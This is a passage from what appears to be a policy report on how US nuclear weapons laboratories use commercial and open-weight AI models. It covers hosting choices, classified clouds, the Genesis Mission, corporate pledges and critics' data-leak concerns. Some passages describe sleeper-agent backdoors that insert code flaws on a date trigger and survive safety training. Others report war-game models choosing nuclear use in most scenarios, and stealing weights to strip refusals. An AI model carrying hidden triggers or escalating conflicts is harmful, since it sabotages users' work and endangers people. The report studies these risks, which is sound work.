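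Anthropic also mentioned research on nuclear deterrence, and teams "potentially spanning classified and unclassified projects". Claude was not handling warhead data, though this wording could easily suggest it was. FedScoop's *Anthropic makes generative AI widely available at major national lab* reported that Livermore would later get a version with FedRAMP High approval, and that even this version would be for unclassified data. FedRAMP is the federal scheme for approving cloud services, and High is its grade for the most sensitive unclassified systems, such as those used in law enforcement and health.

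Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's staff guidance sets the same limit for commercial models accessed through the lab's central gateway. Employees may enter controlled unclassified information, which is not classified but which the government still restricts. They may not enter classified or personal data. *Grounded, Governed, and Scalable* (Westlund, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the gateway offered FedRAMP High models and each user had $500 a year to spend on them.

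A weapons designer could therefore ask a hosted model about published physics or have it write general-purpose code, but could not show it a warhead's dimensions. Some of the model's output can still end up in classified work, because Livermore has one-way links that carry files from its unclassified networks to its classified ones. The arrangement is awkward because, if the code fails on the classified side, the designer can't show the hosted model the data that made it fail.

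For classified work, Livermore has a different service, which runs open-weight models on the lab's own machines. Livermore made this service available in all three of its computing zones, including the secure one, in April 2025, four months before Los Alamos announced o3 on Venado (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2025). The secure zone ran Llama 3.3, a mid-sized model from Meta, on four Nvidia processors. Livermore later told its users that it had added gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but only in the two zones for unclassified work.

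This weakens the argument that weapons scientists need partnerships with frontier developers. Livermore needed no special agreement with Meta, no armed delivery and no promise about how it would use the model. But the model, which has 70 billion parameters and dates from 2024, is far less capable than the leading closed models of 2025, and the difference probably matters most for long, technical problems. Better open-weight models would narrow the gap, but many of the best are Chinese, and US security rules limit which of those a laboratory can use. DOE has banned DeepSeek's models from its equipment, for example, even when a laboratory would run the weights itself.

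### Hosted access and local weights

Claude at Livermore and o3 on Venado illustrate the two main ways to supply a model, and the choice between them determines who has practical control. With hosted access, as at Livermore, both the company and the laboratory can keep records. Livermore can check who has used Claude through audit logs in Anthropic's product, and its own gateway tracks use and spending. If a scientist used o3 on Venado for something OpenAI had ruled out, the company would probably learn of it only from Los Alamos or from its own cleared staff.

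A hosted service also lets the developer run its own filters on conversations. A laboratory with local weights could install similar software, but Anthropic's nuclear classifier would be a poor fit because it is designed to flag conversations about weapons development, which are routine at Los Alamos. A useful filter there would have to distinguish authorised from unauthorised weapons work, which depends on who is asking and what they have permission to know. The laboratory's access controls can help with that, but an outside developer would have very little of the information needed.

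A developer can give every user of a hosted service a new model on the day it comes out. It can also retire the old one, which is a problem for a scientist halfway through a long study that needs the same model throughout. Local weights don't change until someone replaces them. On a classified network, replacing them requires another delivery and security review, and more work by engineers with clearances, so errors that the developer has fixed elsewhere can persist for a long time.

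A company can end hosted access by closing an account, but it needs the laboratory's cooperation to withdraw local weights, even if the contract lets it demand their return or deletion. Weapons scientists therefore have a strong reason to prefer local weights, because the company can't cut off a tool in the middle of their work over a commercial dispute. This lack of control is an equally strong reason for a developer to refuse to provide the weights if it is uneasy about how its model might later be used.

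Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* describes the Defense Department's effort to remove Claude from its classified networks. Swapping in another model takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on Claude takes much longer. Los Alamos would probably have the same trouble, because its scientists quickly came to depend on o3.

A laboratory that keeps a model's weights on its own computers must also trust the file. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tells its scientists to treat a downloaded model like any other software, because files in some common formats can carry hidden code that runs when a user opens them. Scientists who run their own models must also check that Livermore has not withdrawn its approval. These rules deal mainly with models from the internet, and a delivery straight from OpenAI avoids some of the danger. But Los Alamos can't tell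 from the delivery how OpenAI trained the model, or whether anyone tampered with the training data.

Sandia chose an option between the two. It set up its own copy of ChatGPT in its own section of Microsoft's cloud rather than buying an ordinary company licence. Employees can ask it sensitive but unclassified questions. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat*, Sandia was the first site in the nuclear weapons complex to give staff a separate language model of this kind. The weights stay with the cloud provider, but the laboratory has more control over where its questions go.

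### A cloud for Restricted Data

NNSA has since built something similar for secret work. On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system, developed with Amazon Web Services, that can process Restricted Data up to the Secret level. It was the first to get what NNSA calls enterprise authorisation for such data. The system will connect laboratories, production plants and other sites, and give them shared tools for engineering, simulation and data analysis.

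The plants matter here because NNSA's AI work has so far been mostly at the laboratories. A weapon passes from the people who design it to the people who make its parts, and DOE has made speeding up that handover one of the Genesis Mission's challenges. A shared cloud could let a designer in California and an engineer at a plant in another state work from the same files, but it could also give more people access to more secret information. NNSA says that the system maintains the boundaries its mission depends on, but does not describe them.

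NNSA said the cloud would hold its first Genesis Mission work, so the plan clearly includes some form of AI, but it did not say which language models, if any, the cloud would offer. If Amazon can host frontier models there, developers will have an alternative to delivering models by briefcase. The weights would sit in Amazon's secure data centres, the laboratories would send their prompts over a classified network, and a new model could reach every site at once. The developer would also keep more control over its model than OpenAI has over the copy on Venado, although its staff would still need clearances to read any prompts.

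### Mission and Vision

Los Alamos is also getting two new supercomputers, Mission and Vision, under plans that NNSA (2026) set out on July 16, 2026. Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build both using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Los Alamos engineers influenced the chips' design by asking for faster access to memory. One machine is for weapons research and the other is for less sensitive science, so the laboratory should no longer have to choose between the two kinds of work, as it did when it moved Venado.

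NNSA expects to fully deploy the two machines in 2027 and 2028. Only a first server was due to arrive for testing in the summer when Vox had reported, in April, that both would make their debut. By the time both are running, Venado will be approaching the end of its normal life, because a supercomputer at Los Alamos now lasts three to five years, down from five or six. These supercomputers can cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. Brandon Williams, NNSA's administrator, expects the new systems to cut the time needed for discoveries "from months to minutes", but this is a promotional claim that nobody has yet supported by naming a discovery.

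NNSA wants the machines to run AI agents as well as simulations. An agent is a model that uses other software to carry out a task in many steps, so it could in principle set up a simulation, run it, examine the output and try again. Dille (2026), in *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research*, reported in December that Darío Gil, the undersecretary for science, said DOE was already deploying agents across its laboratories. According to a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory page, the lab offers its scientists versions of OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude as agents and runs them in a "sandbox", a closed-off area that limits which files and systems they can reach.

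### A model of the laboratories' own

Some of the laboratories' researchers doubt that a commercial model will ever be enough. Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia said that such models "often fall short" on questions that matter to NNSA, because the specialised data is kept inside the laboratories and no company has trained on it. Si Hammond, who works on advanced computing at NNSA headquarters, concluded that the agency will need a lasting ability to train and retrain models on its classified data. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (2025) reports both views and describes a first attempt at such training.

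Sandia led the project, with Los Alamos and Livermore as partners. Each laboratory has data that it cannot easily share even with the other two, so the researchers used federated learning, in which each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data. Software then averages the three sets of weights and sends the result back for another round, so only weights move between sites. After about a year the laboratories had a working prototype, which they named Chandler after an Arizona city they treat as a midpoint between them.

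The prototype shows that the method works across three different supercomputers, but the model's quality is unproven because the laboratories published no comparison with o3 or Claude. A model trained from scratch on weapons data would lack most of the general ability that makes frontier models useful, so the laboratories are more likely to take a strong model and train it further on secret data. They can do this with open-weight models, but the strongest closed models would be a better starting point. To use one, the laboratories need a developer willing to hand over the weights and let others change them.

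Further training would complicate the partnership. The new weights might contain Restricted Data, in which case the developer could no longer see its own model or learn from the improvements. The laboratories face the same problem among themselves, because a model can memorise passages of its training data and repeat them to someone with no need to know. The researchers behind Chandler are still working on how to prevent this.

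## The case for a shared national research platform

Chandler's developers trained it in three places because the weapons laboratories could not easily pool their data. The Trump administration wants to remove as many such barriers as it can, across all 17 laboratories and in fields unrelated to warheads. Its programme for this, the Genesis Mission, would join the laboratories' data, supercomputers and experiments to commercial AI models in one system.

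The laboratories have unpublished data that commercial models lack, and the instruments to produce more. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the goal as "one cooperative system for research", built around a closed loop in which a model proposes an experiment, a robotic laboratory runs it, and the model uses the results to choose the next one.

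Pooling data should help most where no single institution has enough of it. For example, childhood cancers come in hundreds of rare subtypes, and one hospital may see only a few cases of each. Under a plan in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), the health department will supply data from a national network of cancer centres, and DOE's supercomputers will train models across all the subtypes. A shared platform helps much less in a field that lacks something else, such as staff or instrument time.

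DOE wants to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. There is no agreed measure of scientific productivity, so it may be hard to tell whether the programme has succeeded.

### The executive order

President Trump signed the order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), on November 24, 2025. He compared the effort with the Manhattan Project and told the energy secretary to build an "American Science and Security Platform". DOE was to bring together laboratory supercomputers, secure cloud computing, and data from government, industry and universities. It would use them to train foundation models for particular sciences (large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks in a field) and to run agents that test hypotheses and automate routine work. Robotic laboratories and manufacturing equipment would also connect to the platform.

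The secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges for the platform, 90 days to identify the available computing, including any from companies, and 120 days to choose the first datasets and models. A review of robotic laboratories was due within 240 days. By August 21, 2026 (day 270), the secretary was to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version on at least one challenge, if funds allowed.

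The secretary must also report to the president every year on the platform's status, its scientific results and what the company partnerships have produced. The first report was due on November 24, 2026, but Trump did not require a public version.

Trump set no budget for the Genesis Mission, which Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data* noted came just after massive cuts to federal agencies' research grants. On December 10, DOE announced more than $320 million to begin building the platform, drawn from Trump's tax law and other DOE appropriations (*Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*, 2025). After the mission's first year, some scientists still suspect that it is growing at the expense of other research. In Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026), mission director Darío Gil described his vision of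 an "Internet of Science" and disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission.

Trump gave the platform a security mission as well as a scientific one. He wanted it to draw on universities, weapons production plants and national security sites, and to meet the rules on classified information. NNSA's part became clearer in July 2026, when the White House listed 18 challenges, three of which involve the agency. With the Defense Department, NNSA will use simulation and AI agents to speed up the design, testing and certification of parts for conventional and nuclear weapons. It will also automate testing of new materials for the nuclear complex, and use AI to trace nuclear material, or debris from a detonation, back to its source.

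### The December 2025 agreements

On December 18, 2025, DOE announced that 24 organisations had signed memorandums of understanding to collaborate on the mission. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Intel, and cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services and Oracle (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025). The bar for joining was low, because each signatory had either answered a DOE request for information or already had a relevant project with the laboratories. DOE announced no sums, delivery dates or numbers of users. It promised that products for the mission would be "architecture-agnostic", which presumably means they should not depend on one maker's hardware.

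OpenAI told FedScoop that it took part to work more closely with the laboratories and get frontier models to more of their researchers. Anthropic described its agreement in more detail, but mostly described what it hopes to do. It called the agreement a multi-year partnership with "the potential to affect" work at all 17 laboratories. The company "seeks to" give DOE researchers access to Claude and to a team of engineers, who would build agents for DOE's priorities and software that connects Claude to scientific instruments. It suggested uses ranging from faster permits for energy projects to finding patterns in fifty years of DOE research. It "aspires to" expand its existing work with DOE and refers to the next stage as "potential future arrangements." The two past projects it cites, the nuclear classifier and the use of Claude at Livermore, began before the mission.

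Anthropic mentioned no payment from DOE and no promise of data, but it expects to learn from DOE's scientists how people and models can work together, and to use those lessons in developing its tools. Those lessons could be worth more than the early licence fees to a company that wants to sell to researchers.

An agreement like this can still make it easier for a laboratory director to justify buying Claude or signing a binding research agreement with Anthropic, because DOE has already approved of the company in general terms. However, the agreement did not protect Anthropic from Trump's order against its products about two months later.

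### From a consortium to 278 projects

The Department of Energy launched the Genesis Mission Consortium on February 9, 2026, to bring companies, universities and laboratories together. The research institute RTI International runs it through an intermediary called TechWerx, according to the department's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026). The consortium helps members find partners and respond to funding calls, and members lead working groups on AI models, data standards, computing and robotics.

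The Department of Energy (2026) reported that by July the consortium included all 17 laboratories, five NNSA plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies. Burt (2026), in *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, counted more than 340 members, including 142 universities. The department was only then starting to bring in universities, so Burt may have counted a broader group.

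The main competition for funding opened in March, when DOE offered $293 million for work in more than 20 areas, as GovCon Wire reported. Teams could apply for small first-phase awards or larger second-phase ones. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026), they submitted more than 5,000 proposals, the largest response in DOE's history. In July DOE selected 278, or roughly one in twenty. Universities lead 168 of them, laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4, according to World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* (2026). DOE still had to negotiate with the teams before paying out any money.

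Los Alamos and Sandia lead the 13 energy and materials projects that Horwath reported. The largest award, $60 million over three years, went to Prometheus, a 32-partner project that Idaho National Laboratory leads. Its members want to use AI to help design, license, build and operate nuclear reactors, with people still involved at each stage, and to halve the time to deploy a reactor and the cost of running one. Its partners include Sandia, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services and reactor companies such as Westinghouse and Oklo. The team has raised more than $200 million in cost share and another $30 million in capital from industry. Together these are nearly four times the federal award, although cost share often includes staff time and equipment as well as money.

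Another of the large projects is a computer replica of SPARC, an experimental fusion reactor. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Nvidia and others are building the replica. Gil hopes it will guide the experiments well enough that, within weeks or months of starting up, SPARC will produce more energy than it takes in.

The mission has also spread beyond DOE. At the July summit where DOE announced the awards, the White House put total federal commitments at more than $5 billion, from more than 15 agencies. That total is hard to interpret because the agencies are contributing datasets and facilities as well as grants. NASA (2026) joined on the day of the summit, with a plan to search more than 150 petabytes of data from telescopes and spacecraft. NIST (2026) joined in August with two efforts run by its centres for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure.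 Japan was the first foreign participant, joining in June through a $1 billion partnership with DOE. Gil said in December that 15 agencies would bring their own funding and researchers to the platform in 2027.

### What the companies pledged

In July, DOE said that partners had committed more than $800 million in computing credits, access to models, expertise and some direct funding. Microsoft's share was $60 million, of which $40 million was credits for its Azure cloud over three years and the rest was engineering and help with adoption. Then on October 8, the White House announced that 11 companies had pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and credits to the consortium. Edwards (2026), in *White House Announces Over $6B in Science Initiatives*, broke the sum down by company:

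| Company | Pledge | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion | 42% |
| AMD | $500 million | 21% |
| OpenAI | $200 million | 8% |
| Anthropic | $150 million | 6% |
| Google | $150 million | 6% |
| AMP | $100 million | 4% |
| Emerald AI | $100 million | 4% |
| Amazon Web Services | $50 million | 2% |
| Armada | $50 million | 2% |
| Crusoe | $50 million | 2% |
| Micron | $50 million | 2% |

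Nvidia and AMD, which both make AI chips, pledged more than three-fifths of the money, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together pledged about a fifth. By December, Nvidia put the total from 70 partners at $2.5 billion. That is less than the sum of the July and October figures, so the two announcements probably overlap.

A company that pledges credits is promising service at a price it sets itself. A laboratory can't use credits to pay a technician or repair a detector, and it can't normally spend one company's credits on a rival's product. The pledge may also cost the donor much less than its announced value, especially if the donor's machines would otherwise have been idle.

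If the machines are busy, a researcher with plenty of credits could still end up waiting behind customers who pay the companies full commercial rates for the same computing time. Constantin (2026), in *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research*, noted that nobody had explained how the companies would reserve any of that time for science.

The pledges also cover several years. Nvidia will spend its $1 billion over five years, an average of $200 million a year. The money will go to university research, quantum computing and cloud providers that serve the government, but Nvidia has not said how much each will get, according to Constantin's *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years* (2026). Anthropic's $150 million covers three years and consists of access to Claude and credits for using it from other software, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic将向15个以上美国联邦机构开放Claude*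 (2026).

For a team whose main expense is computing, credits are still nearly as good as cash.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

Critics worry that the mission will tie public science to a few companies. When DOE named its first collaborators, the news site PYMNTS wrote that the move made today's cloud companies and chipmakers "gatekeepers" of federally backed scientific computing.

Nvidia fits that description best. It made the largest pledge and is helping to build DOE's biggest supercomputer for science, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. It also supports other new systems at Argonne and Los Alamos, and takes part in more than 170 of the first-phase projects and all 14 of the second-phase challenges. If Nvidia raised its prices or put commercial customers first, DOE would struggle to replace it quickly, because so much scientific software now runs on its chips.

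DOE can reply that it has signed up competing companies at every level, including AMD and Intel for chips and at least four frontier developers for models. It has also promised not to build around one design. That promise will matter only if DOE keeps it when buying equipment, and free credits will make that harder.

Gil's plans for open models are a better answer, at least for the models themselves. He estimated that about 75% of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) used by the laboratories' 40,000 scientists and engineers would need to come from open models, which the laboratories would adapt with their own data and specialist knowledge. Gil's reason was cost, but the plan would also reduce dependence, because a laboratory can move an open model elsewhere if a cloud provider raises its prices.

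The plan has two weaknesses. Providers would still host the open models, often on Nvidia chips, so the laboratories would depend less on OpenAI or Anthropic but no less on the companies that own and equip the data centres. Token counts are also a poor measure of importance, because routine work such as summarising papers may use most of the tokens, while the hardest problems fall in the remaining quarter and still need the best closed models. DOE could probably cope with losing any one model developer, with some disruption, but losing its main chip supplier would be much worse.

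### Who sets the research agenda

Companies have a large presence in the research itself. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools*, reported that companies outnumbered every other kind of organisation in the 278 teams. DOE required large teams to have an industry partner and encouraged small teams to find one, so a professor with an important problem that interests no company would have had trouble entering the competition for large teams.

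Some companies are both donors and beneficiaries. IBM offered up to $50 million in access to its quantum computers and will lead one of the DOE projects. Nvidia and Idaho National Laboratory have described their collaboration as a "virtuous cycle", in which AI speeds up reactor construction and the reactors power AI. Cheap, reliable nuclear power would benefit many others too, but Nvidia has an obvious commercial interest in that choice of topic.

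The government keeps formal control. The energy secretary drafts the list of challenges and updates it each year, and the president's science adviser reviews it. DOE chose the 278 projects by merit review, and companies lead only 7% of them. Laboratory staff lead the platform and all five of the mission's working teams, according to *Genesis Mission* (Myshatyn, 2026).

This is a good reply to the charge that companies pick the projects, but a weaker one to the worry that they influence which projects are easy to do. Credits make research that relies on AI cheaper but not fieldwork or a new detector, so scientists who are free to choose may still favour work that uses the donors' products. DOE could offset this by paying for costs the credits don't cover, which is one reason the dispute over diverted funds matters.

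### Open science beside weapons work

In its July list, the White House put nuclear weapon components under industrial strength, alongside microelectronics and industrial biology. Some scientists and companies would gladly help with childhood cancer but not with warheads, and a single programme makes it harder to support one without the other. Much of the technology serves both civilian and weapons work anyway. For example, a faster way to test new alloys is useful to both reactor and weapon builders.

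Pooling data could also produce classified information, because DOE can classify a combination of facts that are harmless on their own. A university team might contribute open data and later be unable to publish the results the platform produced from it. This is only a possibility so far, but if it happened, it would discourage the sharing that the mission depends on.

Defenders of the mission can point out that its name covers separate systems. Trump required strict vetting of users and compliance with the classification rules, and NNSA has its own classified cloud for its first Genesis work. Los Alamos and Sandia have also done open science alongside weapons work for decades. These are strong arguments about secrecy, but they don't address the concerns of a company or scientist who objects to weapons work itself. It is unclear, for instance, whether a company can limit its credits to civilian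 research.

Biology may be a harder case than weapons because it has no equivalent of Restricted Data, the legal category that strictly protects nuclear secrets. If an automated laboratory on the shared platform found a way to make a virus more dangerous, no law would make that result secret from the start. The legal think tank LawAI argued that Trump's order was a good occasion to modernise oversight of dual-use research, meaning work that could do both good and harm, because AI, large datasets and automated laboratories will speed up that research.

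## The case for keeping private AI companies and nuclear secrets apart

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute scientist who doubts that Anthropic's nuclear filter has much to catch, also objects to the partnerships on more basic grounds. Khlaaf argues that AI companies are barely regulated and should not get access to sensitive nuclear data that they could not obtain any other way. Khlaaf is a former safety engineer at OpenAI, according to the AI Now Institute.

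*Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, AI Now Institute, 2025) argues that OpenAI's work on weapons security would require the laboratories to give the company nuclear secrets, as training data or in prompts. AI companies don't have the expertise to recognise which material is secret or to manage its misuse. A model trained on nuclear data also keeps some of that data in its weights, and a determined user may be able to extract it.

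The two authors apply the same reasoning to civil nuclear power, because reactors and weapons draw on much the same knowledge, technology and materials, which is why governments control exports of reactor technology. Most of their examples involve AI systems that draft licensing documents for reactors. In a Microsoft proposal they quote, such a system needs "real-time and project specific data" as well as historical records.

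They also worry about the companies' growing power. The firms that want nuclear data are signing contracts for reactor output and pressing governments to approve new designs faster. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has backed Oklo, a reactor start-up that the authors say has access to the government's weapons-grade plutonium. There is no public evidence that anything OpenAI learns at a laboratory reaches Oklo. Still, the overlap is a good reason to include conflict-of-interest terms in the laboratory contracts and to publish those terms.

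The case for separation is probably stronger for the energy laboratories than for Los Alamos. Clearances, guards and closed networks protect Restricted Data. A reactor company's design files may be only commercially confidential or subject to export controls, so they are much more likely to be put on a hosted service.

Other specialists share these concerns but don't favor separation. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, warn that commercial innovation could create new weaknesses in nuclear forces, open new routes to nuclear use, and increase proliferation and terrorism, yet they recommend more engagement with the private sector. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, which followed a meeting of more than 100 experts, argued that companies may be the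 first to notice a new capability but that weapons experts have to judge it. Weapons experts can't make that judgment without contact with the companies.

A one-way separation would address much of both concerns. Government experts could examine the companies' models, but the companies would never see nuclear data. NNSA's testing of Claude came close to this arrangement.

### Arms racing, habit and secrecy

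Some people object to nuclear weapons themselves. In a statement published by the Arms Control Association (2025), the signatories opposed "the building, testing, and deployment of more nuclear weapons" and called for a mutual, verifiable halt. They were not writing about AI, but anyone who agrees with them has a reason to oppose the laboratories' use of AI. They could object to a model that helps NNSA design warheads faster or make parts more cheaply, even if it never leaks information or makes mistakes.

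Bob Webster of Los Alamos told Vox that the laboratory builds weapons "not to do something stupid". Researchers there argue that as long as the country has nuclear weapons, it should make sure they work. This is a fair defence of maintaining old warheads, but it applies less to designing new ones. The disagreement is about deterrence, so learning more about language models won't settle it.

A related fear is that using AI around nuclear weapons will become normal, including in decisions to use them. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026), head of the Arms Control Association, spoke about AI in nuclear weapon systems at an assembly of Nobel laureates in Italy in July 2026. The laureates' declaration asked for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel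 Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

The best-known evidence for this fear comes from Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini play against one another in simulated conflicts. Common Dreams reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the scenarios and showed "little sense of horror or revulsion" at all-out nuclear war.

Payne's result is a good reason to keep these models away from launch decisions. It has little bearing on the use of o3 at Los Alamos, which is separate from the launch systems. A critic could reply that a government used to trusting AI with warhead design will find it easier to trust AI with warnings and targeting, which is plausible, but nobody has documented it happening.

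"They think we're building Skynet; that's not what's going on here at all," Webster told Vox, referring to the AI in the *Terminator* films. Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, said he had never discussed with colleagues how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe. Critics may find this lack of discussion more worrying than reassuring. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that the fixation on AI launching nuclear weapons has led people to neglect more realistic threats.

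Employees of AI companies have objected to military work. In February 2026, Google and OpenAI staff signed an open letter asking their leaders to refuse Pentagon demands that Anthropic had rejected, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Nearly a thousand had signed by the time TechRadar published *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. They were concerned about surveillance and autonomous weapons, so the letter is weak evidence that employees oppose work with the nuclear laboratories.

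The complaint about secrecy comes mostly from groups near the weapons sites. According to the Alliance for Nuclear Accountability, Tri-Valley CAREs, which monitors Livermore, said in May 2026 that the government had decided "in the dark" to increase the laboratory's plutonium and had avoided a public environmental review. Tri-Valley CAREs has also reported that senators objected to a DOE plan to revise or eliminate 46 safety directives. At Los Alamos, critics told Vox that an expansion plan that includes another supercomputing complex does not account for its electricity use, water use and hazardous waste.

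No disarmament group appears to have commented publicly on the AI partnerships themselves, perhaps because there is so little to respond to. A new plutonium building normally requires an environmental study that the public can read and challenge, but a laboratory can put a new model on an existing computer without one.

The *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, says the forum releases material on AI and nuclear threats only after expert review, because a publication could itself spread dangerous information or draw attention to it. That is a good reason to withhold test questions, but not to withhold the number of people who use o3 at the weapons laboratories or what OpenAI's agreement forbids them to do.

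### Whether prompts can reach the company

Guerra and Khlaaf are right that a model can't help much with secret work unless scientists give it secrets, but the model's developer doesn't necessarily see them. When a researcher sends o3 a question, the Venado supercomputer processes it inside Los Alamos, on a closed network with no route to OpenAI.

Information could still get out if an OpenAI engineer with a clearance saw prompts while fixing a fault, or if someone carried out an error log or a used drive. Laboratories have long had rules for this, because the companies that build and repair their supercomputers pose the same problem. An engineer who passed on Restricted Data could also go to prison. It would still help to know what OpenAI's agreement allows its engineers to read and keep, which neither side has made public.

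Hosted services carry more risk. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, explains that a document given to a commercial model could be used in later training or held in a temporary cache that the provider can see. Livermore protects secrets mainly by banning people from entering classified data, which depends on thousands of people following the rule every day. Someone who pastes a classified paragraph into Claude by mistake has sent it to a computer outside the laboratory, and deleting the conversation doesn't undo that.

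If NNSA's new cloud for Restricted Data hosts commercial models, the prompts will stay on a classified system, but the laboratories will have to trust Amazon's engineers as well as their own.

There is no publicly known case of Restricted Data reaching an AI company through a model. But an undetected leak would not appear in the public record, and DOE would probably classify the details of a detected one.

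A closed network also does not protect against a model that someone has tampered with before delivery. Guerra and Khlaaf point to research on "sleeper agents", models with hidden bad behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. In the best-known experiment, from 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove this behaviour. A model like this on Venado could not send secrets to anyone, but it could put errors into a scientist's program.

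### Leaks between cleared users

Secrets are more likely to leak from one cleared person to another. Three laboratories share Venado, but a Livermore designer has no automatic right to see Los Alamos's work on a different warhead. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the software company Unstructured, described the same problem to German. An analyst who covers Iraq should not be reading reports from agents in China. Raymond said "compartmentalization goes out the window" if the agency trains a single assistant on everything, because the analyst can ask it for those reports.

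Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, called this "kind of a Catch-22". A model that has learned enough to do its job has also learned too much.

The usual safeguard is to keep the secrets out of the model's weights. In retrieval-augmented generation, documents stay in a separate library. When a user asks a question, software searches the parts of the library that the user is allowed to read and copies the relevant passages into the prompt, and the model uses them to answer. The system can then erase the session. Because the model isn't trained on the documents, it can't reveal them to the next user.

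This moves access control from the model to the document library, where security staff have far more experience. They can give each document a list of permitted readers and check it before every search. The method still fails if the lists are wrong. Even correct lists may not be enough at a weapons laboratory, because need-to-know depends on the task as well as the person. A designer allowed to read each of ten reports may still have no need-to-know for a summary a model could make of them. Under DOE's compilation rule, that summary could also be more highly classified than any of the ten reports.

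Training a model on secret data, or tuning an existing one on it, removes this control. Guerra and Khlaaf cite work in which researchers recovered training images from image generators, and others have recovered training text from language models. The safest rule would be to limit a tuned model to users cleared to see everything in its training data. That might suit a small team working on one warhead, but it would defeat the purpose of a model for all three laboratories.

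The Pentagon apparently intends to accept some of this risk. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* describes a plan for AI companies to train military versions of their models on classified data. At the nuclear laboratories, the closest known project is Chandler, whose developers have not yet solved the memorisation problem. Los Alamos has not said that it has tuned o3, so as far as the public record shows, the danger has not yet arisen.

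### Rules on data, ownership and vetting

President Trump's Genesis Mission order leaves most of the protections for the energy secretary to write. It requires the secretary to produce standard agreements for using data and sharing models, and to decide who owns inventions, including those from AI-directed experiments. Outside partners must follow "uniform and stringent" rules on data access and cybersecurity, and the secretary must vet everyone who wants to use the platform. The order sets deadlines for choosing datasets and demonstrating the platform, but none for these protections. LawAI noted that the order doesn't cite any specific regulations.

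The Department of Energy's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, published on December 29, 2025, requires staff to check that a tool is approved for the kind of data they plan to enter. They must also consider their prompts together as well as individually, and ask a classification official before entering anything they think might be classified. The department also requires controls on who may use or tune a model, with stricter controls for more sensitive data. If a model unexpectedly produces restricted information, staff must treat it like any other data spill.

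These are sensible rules, but they hardly apply to weapons work. DOE excluded AI that is a component of a national security system, which almost certainly covers Venado's classified work. It also left contractors, who run all three weapons laboratories, under its older orders. Much basic and applied research is also exempt, but the rules do cover research that develops AI applications for national use, such as the Genesis Mission.

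DOE's older orders are strict about secrets, but they suit model weights poorly because DOE designed them for documents, parts and people. A classification officer marks a report after reading it, and nobody can read a file of weights to tell which secrets it contains. The cautious solution is to classify the whole file at the level of the most sensitive item in its training data.

DOE has mostly kept its existing rules on ownership. Contractors' rights in what they produce with AI depend on the patent and data terms of their contracts, and federal employees' inventions fall under the government's patent policy. Neither rule gives an AI company a share of the results, so it could claim one only through its own agreement with the laboratory. The cases Trump's order mentions remain unsettled. US patent law requires a human inventor, so if an agent chooses a new alloy and a robot makes it, the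 laboratory may struggle to identify an inventor for the patent application.

DOE also warned that prompts and answers may count as federal records, which people can request under the Freedom of Information Act. Classified exchanges would be exempt, but other records might show outsiders some of the ways DOE uses these models in its ordinary work.

Vetting is less reassuring. The Department of Energy's (DOE's) internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, said in *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025) that DOE needed to give its research-security vetting centre enough resources. DOE had adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2021 but had still not finished the formal wording for organisations it funds. Officials replied that they had improved the vetting of foreign nationals and made reviews more consistent. These findings concern research theft in general. An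 AI company's engineer who works on a classified network has to pass a separate and much more thorough clearance investigation, so a weak vetting centre is more likely to affect the hundreds of university and company teams joining the Genesis Mission.

### Where the weights are safest

The companies also have to protect their models' weights, because a thief who had them could bypass the developer's filters and train away the model's refusals. An employee could copy the weights, a hacker could use an administrator's password, and others could get in through a supplier's software or steal a drive on its way to a customer.

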